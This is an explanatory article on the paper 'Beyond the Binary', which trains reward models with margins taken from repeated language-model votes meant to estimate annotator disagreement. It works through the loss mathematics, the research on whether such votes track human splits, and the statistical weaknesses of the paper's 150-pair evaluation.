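# Beyond the Binary: Training Reward Models on Synthetic Annotator Disagreement

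## Why one person's choice is a weak guide to what many users prefer

*Beyond the Binary* is a paper about reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and so shape how it learns to answer. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He of New York University, Chuanyang Jin of Johns Hopkins University and Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford wrote the paper and presented it in December 2024 at SoLaR, a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

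A reward model usually learns from one person's choice between two answers, but the finished chatbot serves millions of people who would not all choose alike. When users would disagree, a single choice doesn't show how divided they are, so the reward model's scores become a poor guide to how many people would prefer each answer. *Beyond the Binary* proposes having a language model vote repeatedly on each pair and training the reward model with a margin, a number that is large when the votes agree and small when they are divided.

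### How a reward model learns from choices

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) outlines the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and train a reward model on these comparisons to score any answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This last step also passes the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer into the language model.

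A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Take two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward gap, Δ, is the score of A minus the score of B. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns this gap into a predicted probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%, and a gap of −2.2 gives about 10%. Adding 100 points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

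For a pair in which the annotator chose A, the Bradley-Terry loss is:

loss = −log σ(Δ)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.11 at a gap of 2.2 and 2.31 at a gap of −2.2. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the chosen answer relative to the other.

### What one label leaves out

Padmakumar and colleagues want the reward model to predict the fraction of users who would prefer answer A to answer B. They write this population preference as p*. If 6 of 10 users prefer A, then p* is 0.6, and the corresponding reward gap is about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6.

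A dataset with one annotator per pair cannot record that 60% of users prefer response A to response B. It records only "A" or "B", and a randomly chosen annotator will pick "B" four times in ten. If the label is "A", the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, from 0.51 at the correct gap of 0.41 to 0.11 at 2.2 and 0.007 at 5, so nothing in the label indicates that the gap should stop at 0.41. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting. This limits how much one label can change the scores, but it adds no information about how many people share the annotator's preference.

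### What many labels can repair

A reward model does not learn each pair in isolation, though, and here the problem is less hopeless than the single pair suggests. Imagine many similar pairs, each with one label from a different person, where 60% of the labels favour the A-like answer. The average loss is now

−[0.6 log σ(Δ) + 0.4 log σ(−Δ)]

and it has a lowest point, exactly where σ(Δ) equals 0.6. It is 0.67 at a gap of 0.41, 0.99 at 2.2 and 2.01 at 5. Overconfidence costs something again, even though no pair has more than one label. This fits a body of statistical work, which *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews, showing that maximum-likelihood fitting recovers the true parameters when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model.

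*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models that act as judges and state a probability. If the training reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest for the true probability, then one binary label per pair is enough to recover p* in expectation. The paper also compares collecting one label on each of 50,000 prompts with collecting ten on each of 5,000. With the best scoring rule, the Gemma-2-9B model had a mean squared error of 0.076 with single labels and 0.097 with ten per prompt. This difference can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the single-label models were trained with reinforcement learning and the others with supervised training. With the other scoring rule, the advantage of single labels disappeared on a second model. The annotators were also simulated by a language model playing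 randomly drawn personas.

Pooling of this kind depends on the model recognising which pairs are contested, and in practice it may not. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that Bradley-Terry models favoured one answer about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

Reward models also have a limit that better learning cannot remove, because they give each answer only one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when annotators differ in ways the data do not record, standard preference learning combines their views by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, that rule can fail to choose an option that beats every other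 one head-to-head. Suppose three users rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But B beats C unanimously, so B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%. If all three pairs appear equally often in training, the reward model will score B above A, although p* for A against B is 0.6.

A single choice also doesn't show how strong a preference is. Suppose six users prefer A by a utility gap of 3, so that each picks A about 95% of the time, and four prefer B by a gap of 9. A wins 57% of single comparisons, but the average gap is 1.8 in favour of B. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain why adding users does not help here: one comparison per user reveals the expected share of wins, which can favour a different option from average utility. *Direct Alignment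 with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who gave which label. Repeated questions to the same person do help, but large datasets rarely have them. One dataset that Aiyer and Shao cite, from the model-comparison site LM Arena, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

*Beyond the Binary* targets p*, a share of votes, which single labels can in principle reveal. But even a reward model that predicted p* perfectly would not measure how much anyone cared.

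### Disagreement as error and as difference

Whether p* is worth predicting depends on what a split among annotators means. For decades, researchers in language processing assumed that each item had one correct label. They treated disagreement as a fault in the data and removed it with clearer instructions or a majority vote. On that view, a 6–4 split is a noisy measurement of which answer is really better, and the right response is to find out.

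*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) traces the move away from this assumption. Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for legitimate disagreement, as opposed to mistakes such as misreading the task or clicking the wrong button. This variation appears even in tasks where researchers had expected none, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. It is common in preference data. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the pairs in the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, mostly over matters of taste. If the disagreement does reflect differences in taste, a majority vote discards information about users' preferences that a developer would want.

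Two different answers to a question can both be right. Asked when Malaysia became independent, some people will say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and others 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians mark answers to 107 locally relevant prompts as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three answers, so a label that picks a single winner would have discarded at least one acceptable answer. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random acceptance at that rate would give about 80%. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of real difference.

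Kirk had led a much larger effort to record such differences, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The team recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and values. In the conversations they could raise anything they liked, something that reflected their values, or something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which, unlike a binary label, shows how strongly the participant preferred one answer to another.

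In PRISM, people's ratings differed even when the prompt was the same; one cluster of participants who asked whether God exists contained seven religious and seven irreligious people. The models' rankings also depended on who was sampled. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others, though chance alone would give 25%, so it may well have won most of its head-to-head comparisons. PRISM is good evidence that preferences vary across people, but it is a poor guide to how often they do in everyday use, because its participants skew white, Western and educated, and its instructions steered them towards contentious subjects.

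Later work on the same dataset complicates both readings of disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one PRISM participant had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In about 20% of 683 such comparisons, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated an identical exchange, "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100. Some of this variation comes from the rating slider, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge adds noise. But decades of survey research support the larger claim that people often answer without any settled preference. Mid-range values of p* are therefore ambiguous. A value of 0.5 may describe two camps who care a great deal or a group of people who do not care at all. A reward gap of 0 is the right prediction in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell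 them apart.

### Three kinds of pluralism, and the one number this paper wants

Researchers who take the differences to be real call the goal of accommodating them pluralistic alignment, which means building AI systems that can represent diverse human values and perspectives. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that RLHF fits models to an average preference and treats human variation as noise, and they define three forms that pluralism could take in a model. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

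- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The model would lay out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for keeping current access. Someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance.
- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model would follow that priority through. Broad group labels invite stereotypes here.
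- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three options, so would the model's answers. This requires a choice of population, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

Predicting p* is closest to the distributional form, since success means matching a population's shares, but this applies only to the reward model. Training a language model to maximise the reward model's scores still favours always giving the answer that 60% prefer, though less strongly when the gap in scores is small. A reward model can also match the overall share while getting each group wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model that swaps these probabilities still predicts the overall 50% exactly.

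Padmakumar and colleagues explicitly aim for a single aggregate prediction. They call their approach utilitarian, with every user weighted equally, but it ignores how strongly each user feels, which makes it closer to an opinion poll than to a sum of welfare. They say the framework could accommodate other weightings, and they concede that their method does not settle how to represent minority views fairly. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong to assume preferences must be aggregated, and that personalised or community-specific models may be better.

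They also cite critics who object to basing alignment on preferences at all, among them Iason Gabriel, John Tasioulas, and Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and they mention alternatives such as public deliberation and written principles for a model to follow. They stay with preference data because choosing between two answers is far easier for an annotator than writing an ideal one, and because training on such choices has worked surprisingly well at making models friendly, helpful and good at understanding what a user wants. They therefore expected developers, especially in industry, to keep using it whether or not it is the best method. So far they have been right. According to Lambert's September 2026 account, RLHF is only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but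 it is still the main method for training on human preferences.

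## How to estimate disagreement with a language model and train on it

Asking several people to choose between two answers shows how much they disagree. Padmakumar and colleagues call this the gold standard for their method, but re-annotating existing datasets would cost too much. They instead use what they call a silver version, in which a language model supplies the extra judgments. The original human label still determines which answer training favours, and the synthetic votes affect only how strongly training favours it.

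### Ten votes on each pair

The voting model is Llama-3 70B Instruct, which led the open-weight models on Stanford's HELM benchmark when Padmakumar and colleagues ran their experiments. They show it the user's prompt and two answers, labelled A and B, and tell it to identify the better one. "Better" means factually correct for a question and helpful without causing harm in a conversation. The model must reply with only "Choice: A" or "Choice: B". They collect ten replies for every training pair.

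The replies can differ because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and draws one at random. Padmakumar and colleagues use nucleus sampling with top-p set to 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. They intend the randomness to mimic the variability of a group of annotators.

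If v of the n votes go to one answer, the margin is:

m = |v − n/2| / (n/2)

| Split of ten votes | 10–0 | 9–1 | 8–2 | 7–3 | 6–4 | 5–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The sampling settings affect these margins more than one would expect from the formula. Each vote is determined by the single token sampled after "Choice:". If the model gives A a probability of 92% and B 8%, A alone passes the 90% threshold, so nucleus sampling never draws B and the vote is 10–0. At 85% and 15%, both letters can be drawn, and B gets an average of 1.5 of the ten votes. The paper doesn't give the temperature, a second setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. A low temperature would produce more unanimous votes, so anyone repeating the procedure should fix and record both settings.

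Ten draws also give a noisy estimate. A model that gives each letter exactly 50% will split 5–5 only about a quarter of the time, and its average margin will be 0.25 instead of 0, because the formula counts a chance lean in either direction as agreement. A hundred votes would bring that average down to 0.08. With an open-weight model, reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly takes less compute than sampling, provided that "Choice:" is already in place. The format matters. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of human and model judges, probabilities read this way matched 94.6% of a model's written judgments when the researchers filled in the surrounding format first, and 47.2% when they read a bare digit.

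### Whether the votes divide where people do

The prompt doesn't mention other people, so ten replies to it measure how evenly one model's probability is split between two verdicts. That split is a useful stand-in for p* only if it is most even on the pairs that users disagree about. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this kind of substitution is mixed.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, distinguish disagreement between people, which comes from differences in perception and background, from the spread of a model's sampled outputs. For each of 2,000 Reddit comments, they sampled 40 emotion labels from each of four models and compared the spread of those labels with the spread of the human annotators' labels. The rank correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24. Each comment had only three to five annotators,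 so the human spread is a rough measurement. But a small model fine-tuned on human labels from the same dataset reached 0.47, so the human spread could be predicted better than the sampled labels predicted it.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the voting procedure in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* They compared two ways of getting a predicted split from a model. In one, the model gives the proportion of annotators who would choose a given label. In the other, the model gives the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers count the answers. They ran 120 matched comparisons, using models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

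They scored the predictions in three ways. Variance correlation measures whether the model predicts more even splits on items where people are more evenly split. Distributional distance is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual shares. The F1 score measures how well the model predicts the majority label. Stated proportions estimated disagreement better than sampling, winning 95.0% of comparisons on variance correlation and 92.5% on distance. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, as stated proportions won only 28.3% of comparisons on F1.

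The preference data came from HelpSteer2, a dataset with several annotators per pair. Llama-3.3 70B, a later relative of the model that Padmakumar and colleagues used, gave these results without written reasoning or worked examples:

| HelpSteer2 measure | Stated proportion | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance correlation (higher is better) | 0.171 | 0.024 |
| Distance from human shares (lower is better) | 0.263 | 0.412 |
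| F1 on the majority label (higher is better) | 0.717 | 0.673 |
| Distance on the most contested pairs (lower is better) | 0.294 | 0.467 |

A correlation of 0.024 means the sampled votes carried almost no information about which pairs were contested. This isn't an exact replication, because it used a temperature of 0.7 and a prompt requesting the majority's label instead of the model's own verdict. But both prompts require the model to pick a single winner, and votes from the prompt that never mentions annotators seem unlikely to track their disagreement better.

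The stated proportions were better but still not good. On the most contested pairs, letting the model reason in writing before it stated a proportion cut its error from 0.294 to 0.170. A fixed guess of 50% would have missed by at most 0.17, because the minority always made up between a third and a half of the annotators. Worked examples increased the distance in every HelpSteer2 comparison. Across all five datasets, models trained to reason using problems with checkable answers usually did worse on contested items than their conventional counterparts. Some of the disagreement in HelpSteer2 may be unpredictable from the text, since two small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on its human annotations had variance correlations of 0.003 and 0.020 on the random sample.

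Newer models also estimate disagreement better when they state numbers. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B give a probability for each category on two datasets of news and online comments. In all six comparisons, the probabilities were closer to the human vote shares than the model's single top choice was. A developer using the margin method could therefore ask the model what percentage of users would prefer answer A, call it q, and set m = |2q − 1|. This takes one query instead of ten.

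Padmakumar and colleagues' prompt makes the model choose between two responses even when they are paraphrases of each other. The prompt could also allow a third reply. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models that could answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" were less certain on questions where three human annotators disagreed.

### Polling several models

Another remedy is to collect votes from different models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The three authors, all doctoral students, classified the same texts. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models giving a positive label. This is 0 when the models are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the studies where the humans agreed more, model disagreement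 averaged 0.075 on texts where all three humans agreed and 0.250 on texts where they split. In the studies where they agreed less, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

The same team also ran seven of the models ten times each on every text, which is close to what Padmakumar and colleagues did. Only three of the seven changed their answers significantly more often on texts that divided the humans. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, changed its answer on 31% of divided texts and 13% of the rest. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer on about 2% of divided texts, so ten votes from it would nearly always have been unanimous. However, these tasks involved applying written coding rules, and the disagreement came largely from ambiguous rules and texts. People who disagree about which chatbot answer they prefer may do so for reasons that no panel of models captures.

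The models should come from different companies. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), predictions varied substantially more between providers than between models from the same provider, and telling a model to imitate particular experts added little variation. Adding models to even a diverse panel soon stops helping, because models share many of their errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that the pooled labels of 32 models matched human label distributions on three language-inference tasks only about as well as 2.3 to 3.75 independent human labels would. They extrapolated that adding any number of similar models would raise this to at most 4. Three or four human labels per pair may therefore be as useful as the whole panel, if a developer can afford them.

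Collecting more votes also won't correct a bias that the votes share. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared model and human verdicts on 23 pairs of AI systems. One model judge failed to recover the overall human preference on 16 pairs at any sample size tested. Two others matched it on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs, so those two judges were less noisy than individual people. Lower noise helps in finding the winner but makes it harder to estimate how people split.

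A panel's votes may also represent some people better than others. The three judges in *Whose Gold?* agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts when the two groups' majorities differed. Before labelling a whole dataset, it makes sense to have several people from the intended user population judge a few hundred pairs and check that the synthetic splits follow theirs.

### How the margin changes training

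With the votes collected, training subtracts the margin from the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry loss, an idea adapted from Meta's Llama 2. If Δ is the score of the answer the human chose minus the score of the other, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

A unanimous pair needs a gap one point larger than an evenly split pair to reach the same loss. During training, each example pushes the gap Δ wider with a strength set by the loss gradient, σ(m − Δ), where m is the margin. Raising m from 0 to 1 increases the push from 0.27 to 0.50 at a gap of 1, and from 0.05 to 0.12 at a gap of 3. At a gap of −3, where the reward model has the pair badly wrong, the margin makes little difference, raising the push only from 0.95 to 0.98. The margin mainly keeps widening the gap on pairs that the reward model already ranks as the annotator did.

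When the votes on a pair split 5–5, m is 0, so the loss equals the ordinary loss and has the same weakness on contested pairs.

Padmakumar and colleagues describe the margin as regularization, which usually means restraining a model from fitting its training labels too closely. The margin does this only in a relative sense, because it strengthens the push on pairs whose votes lean one way without weakening it on any other pair. Contested pairs therefore have less relative influence, which can still matter in practice because all pairs adjust the same parameters and training is short. Common optimizers such as Adam also scale their steps by the typical size of the gradient, so stronger pushes from unanimous pairs leave contested pairs a smaller share of each step. A negative margin would directly restrain the model from fitting contested pairs, but the formula never produces one.

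### Why accurate votes still exaggerate majorities

The paper doesn't work out where this loss settles, but the calculation is short. Take many similar pairs, as in the earlier example of pooled labels, and suppose that a share p of the human labels favours A and that every pair has the same margin m. With Δ now the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is:

−[p log σ(Δ − m) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m)]

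The lowest point is where the push from the A labels equals the push from the B labels:

p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ)

If m is 0, this reduces to the earlier result, σ(Δ) = p. For any other margin, writing x for e^Δ turns the condition into a quadratic equation, (1 − p)x² − (2p − 1)e^m x − p = 0, and the reward model's predicted share is x / (1 + x) at the positive root. Now suppose that the synthetic votes are perfect and split exactly as the human labels do, so that m = |2p − 1|:

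| Share preferring A | Margin | Correct gap | Best gap under the margin loss | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 1.81 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.91 | 0.95 |

The prediction that minimizes the loss overstates every majority. The error is only a few percentage points when the votes match how people are split, but it grows when the votes are more one-sided, as sampled votes often are. If 60% of users prefer A and all 10 of the language model's votes are for A, the prediction that minimizes the loss is 0.68.

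Actual training may stop before it reaches these values, and the calculation assumes that similar pairs can be treated as one group. Still, the loss gives no reason to expect better-calibrated predictions, so the improvement that Padmakumar and colleagues measured needs another explanation, such as the greater influence of unanimous pairs. If the votes are perfect, a 70% majority still gets a larger gap than a 60% one despite the distortion, so a developer could correct the predictions afterwards with a calibration curve fitted to pairs that have several human labels.

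### When the votes contradict the human label

The absolute value in the margin formula discards the direction of the vote. Suppose the annotator chose A and the model votes ten times for B. The margin is 1, the same as if all ten votes had been for A, so training pushes A's score up harder. When A already scores 1 above B, the margin raises this push from 0.27 to 0.50. The label may be a mistake or a minority view, or the annotator may be right and the model wrong, but in none of these cases is unanimous opposition a reason to trust the label more.

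Such conflicts can be common. If 30% of people prefer B, a model that always picks A will contradict about 30% of the labels.

The natural fix is a signed margin, equal to the votes for the annotator's choice minus the votes against it, divided by n. It runs from −1 to 1, and ten opposing votes now reduce the push at a gap of 1 to 0.12. But the original method also gives minority labels a margin, which partly offsets the exaggeration of the majority. A signed margin removes this offset and gives the model's votes much more influence. A milder option is to keep the margin when the votes support the label and set it to 0 when they oppose it. The next table applies the same calculation to all three versions when 70% of human labels favour A, so the correct prediction is always 0.70.

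| Synthetic votes | Original margin | Signed margin | Zero when opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–3 for A | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 10–0 for A | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 10–0 for B | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the voting model is wrong with high confidence, and the signed margin reverses a 70% human majority. The original margin keeps the right winner but exaggerates its lead. Setting opposed margins to 0 also keeps the right winner, with a smaller error, so it is the safer default unless the developer has evidence that the voting model is more reliable than the annotators.

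Whichever version they choose, developers should count the pairs on which eight or more votes oppose the label, and read a sample of them. If most are annotation mistakes, the labels need cleaning. If the voting model is usually wrong, its margins aren't fit to use.

Some one-sided votes will reflect only the order of the answers. Padmakumar and colleagues' template always places the first answer under A, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tested eight model judges on human preference pairs, found that answer order affected their verdicts. A judge that always picks the first answer would produce a 10–0 split and a margin of 1 on every pair. Collecting five votes in each order would instead produce a 5–5 split and a margin of 0. The two sets of five should be stored separately to identify splits caused by answer order, which are not evidence of how people would divide.

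## How the method was tested and what the results show

The margin loss overstates majorities even when the votes are accurate, so the case for the method depends on test results. Padmakumar and colleagues tested their reward model on 150 pairs of answers. Its predictions followed annotators' estimates more closely than an existing reward model's predictions did, with the largest gain on conversations from PRISM. But the sample is small, and the two models may differ in more than the margin.

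### Two reasons why users might split

Padmakumar and colleagues classify subjective pairs by whether the prompt has one correct answer or several, and by whether a reader can tell the two answers apart. A question about the boiling point of water has one correct answer, while a request for a birthday poem has many. They use "indistinguishable" for answers that a reader can't tell apart, such as two summaries that state the same facts in slightly different words.

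Annotators can split over a subjective pair for two different reasons, and both can apply at once. People who disagree about two birthday poems may have lasting differences in taste, while people choosing between paraphrases mostly have no preference, so their choices will vary at random.

The classification leaves out some disagreement. Zhang and colleagues sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Users can disagree about style even when a prompt has one correct answer, for instance if both responses are correct but one is three times as long.

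### The test pairs and the annotators

The test set has 25 pairs from each of six datasets. Four of the datasets also supplied training data: WebGPT (answers to questions, written using web search), OpenAI Summarize (summaries of Reddit posts), InstructGPT-J (synthetic answers to instructions) and Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models were not trained on the other two, PRISM and UltraFeedback. PRISM contains conversations that Kirk's team recorded with people around the world, and UltraFeedback contains answers rated by GPT-4.

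Three annotators answered the same questions about the pairs. They said whether the prompt had one correct answer or several, and whether the two responses were clearly different or "essentially the same content". Then they estimated how many of ten different people would prefer response A and how many response B.

The test compares the reward model with annotators' guesses about p*, the share of users who prefer A, not with a count of real preferences. There is a reasonable case for this, since three real votes can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, whereas three people's estimates can express a 60–40 split. But people tend to overestimate how many others share their own choices. The question also doesn't say who the ten people are, so the annotators may have pictured different populations. For PRISM, a higher score means closer agreement with these three annotators, not with PRISM's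 participants.

Errors in the estimates also limit how well any model can score. If 70% of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences in p* and the rest were random error, a reward model that predicted p* exactly would reach a correlation of about 0.84 with them.

The printed form's list of possible splits also includes "10 A 0 B" twice and omits "0 A 10 B". This is probably a typing error in the appendix, but if the annotators used the same list, they could not record that everyone would prefer B.

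### What correlation and L1 distance miss

Padmakumar and colleagues report two measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely the predictions and the annotators' estimates follow a linear relation, where 1 is a perfect positive relation and 0 is none. L1 distance is the average absolute difference between the two, so predicting 70% when the annotators expect 60% is an error of 0.10.

Correlation is unaffected by the scale of the predictions. If the annotators expect shares of 10%, 50% and 90%, a model that predicts 48%, 50% and 52% has a correlation of 1, although every prediction is close to an even split. L1 distance penalizes that mistake, but it can still be low for a model that always predicts close to 50%.

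An artificial case shows why both correlation and L1 distance are needed. Suppose the true shares are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model that gives 100% to whichever answer the majority prefers makes the same prediction for a 51% majority as for a 99% one, yet its correlation is 0.87 and its L1 distance is 0.25. A model that predicts 50% on every pair has the same L1 distance, but its correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary.

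Correlation also depends on which answer in each pair is labeled A. Swapping the labels on a pair turns a share of 0.9 into 0.1, which can change the correlation across the whole set but leaves the L1 distance the same. Anyone repeating the test should randomize the order of the answers or count every pair in both orders.

Halpern et al. (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, set a target closer to what a developer would want. They train a collection of reward functions and ask that, on every pair, the proportion of functions that prefer one answer match the fraction of annotators who prefer it. A single reward model that predicts these fractions would meet the equivalent standard if the L1 distance between its predictions and the actual fractions were 0, but a correlation of 1 would not be enough.

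### How the existing reward model did

The baseline is a reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. It uses DeBERTa-V3, a small language model from Microsoft. Its predictions correlated with the annotators' estimates at 0.572 on prompts with several correct answers, compared with 0.802 on prompts with one correct answer.

This difference is probably not due to chance, though the exact strength of the evidence depends on how many pairs each group contains, and the paper's counts are unreliable. Of the 150 pairs, 106 had several correct answers, which should leave 44 with one. Padmakumar and colleagues give subgroup sizes of 40 and 34, which they appear to have swapped, and neither brings the total to 150. The discrepancy makes little difference here, because a standard test gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03 for anywhere from 34 to 44 single-answer pairs.

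The difference is harder to interpret, because correlation falls when the quantity being predicted varies less. A reward model whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on every kind of prompt would show a correlation of about 0.83 if the true shares had a standard deviation of 0.3, as they might when one answer is right and the other wrong. The correlation would be 0.60 if the shares were bunched closer to the middle, with a standard deviation of 0.15. These correlations are close to the ones in the paper, even though the model in this example is no worse at subjective prompts. Some of the reported drop may therefore come from the narrower range of the estimates.

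The results for paraphrases don't fit Padmakumar and colleagues' claim in the abstract that reward models correlate weakly with user preferences for both kinds of subjective example. The correlation was practically the same for indistinguishable answers (0.631) as for distinguishable ones (0.640), and the L1 distance was smaller for the indistinguishable answers. That is unsurprising, since a reward model tends to give near-identical texts near-identical scores, and a reward gap close to 0 already predicts an even split. The evidence of a problem comes from prompts with several correct answers.

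### What changed with the margin

Training with the margin raised the correlation in all four of these groups:

| Test pairs | Number | Baseline | With margin | Rough 95% interval for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.43–0.69 |
| PRISM | 25 | 0.472 | 0.658 | 0.09–0.73 |
| Both unfamiliar datasets | 50 | 0.377 | 0.488 | 0.11–0.59 |
| All four familiar datasets | 100 | 0.734 | 0.749 | 0.63–0.81 |

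The groups overlap, so the four successes are not independent. For example, the PRISM pairs are also in the unfamiliar group, and many are probably in the group with several correct answers.

The gains were also uneven, with worse results on WebGPT and InstructGPT-J and a higher L1 distance on UltraFeedback. If a model's reward gaps become too wide, its L1 distance can get worse even when its correlation does not, and the margin loss encourages this kind of error. For a developer who plans to read the scores as percentages, the L1 results matter more than the correlations in the table.

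### Could the gains be chance?

The intervals in the table are a rough guide to how much a correlation might change with a different sample of the same size. Each is calculated by converting the correlation r to z = atanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs, and converting the two results back with tanh. PRISM has only 25 pairs, and its interval runs from almost no relation to a strong one. In every row, the value with the margin lies inside the baseline's interval.

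That doesn't show that the gains are due to chance. Both models scored the same pairs, so an unusually hard set of pairs would have lowered both correlations, and a paired test can allow for this. Such a test requires both models' predictions on each pair, which Padmakumar and colleagues haven't published. Under a standard test for two correlations measured on the same items, the gain on prompts with several correct answers would be significant at the 5% level only if the two models' predictions correlated at about 0.94 or more. For PRISM, the threshold is about 0.85.

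Two reward models with similar training could plausibly agree that closely, so the PRISM gain may well pass a significance test. However, PRISM stands out among the six datasets because its gain was so large. If the margin had no effect, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 26% of the time.

A larger test would settle much of this. If the two models' predictions correlate at 0.9, a study would need about 340 pairs with several correct answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain from 0.572 to 0.626, or about 480 pairs in total at the proportions in this test. Later benchmarks are bigger. *RMGAP* (2026) has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety, but it tests whether a reward model favours the response that suits a particular preference, not whether it can predict how a population would divide.

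### The missing comparisons

More pairs would not show that the margin caused the improvement, because the baseline is a model that Open Assistant had already trained, and the paper includes no version that Padmakumar's team retrained the same way without the margin. Differences in training settings, data mix or random seed could account for some of the gain. The obvious control is to run the same code with m set to 0 on every pair, preferably with several seeds. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, testing its method against a standard Bradley-Terry model, one trained on majority labels and one that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, all built on Llama-3 models.

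Even a gain over that control could come from using any margin at all, regardless of how the votes were split. Giving every pair the same margin would test this, as would shuffling the margins among pairs at random. If the shuffled version did equally well, the synthetic votes would have contributed no useful information about which pairs divide people. This is a real possibility because sampled votes tracked human disagreement poorly when Ni and colleagues tested them on HelpSteer2.

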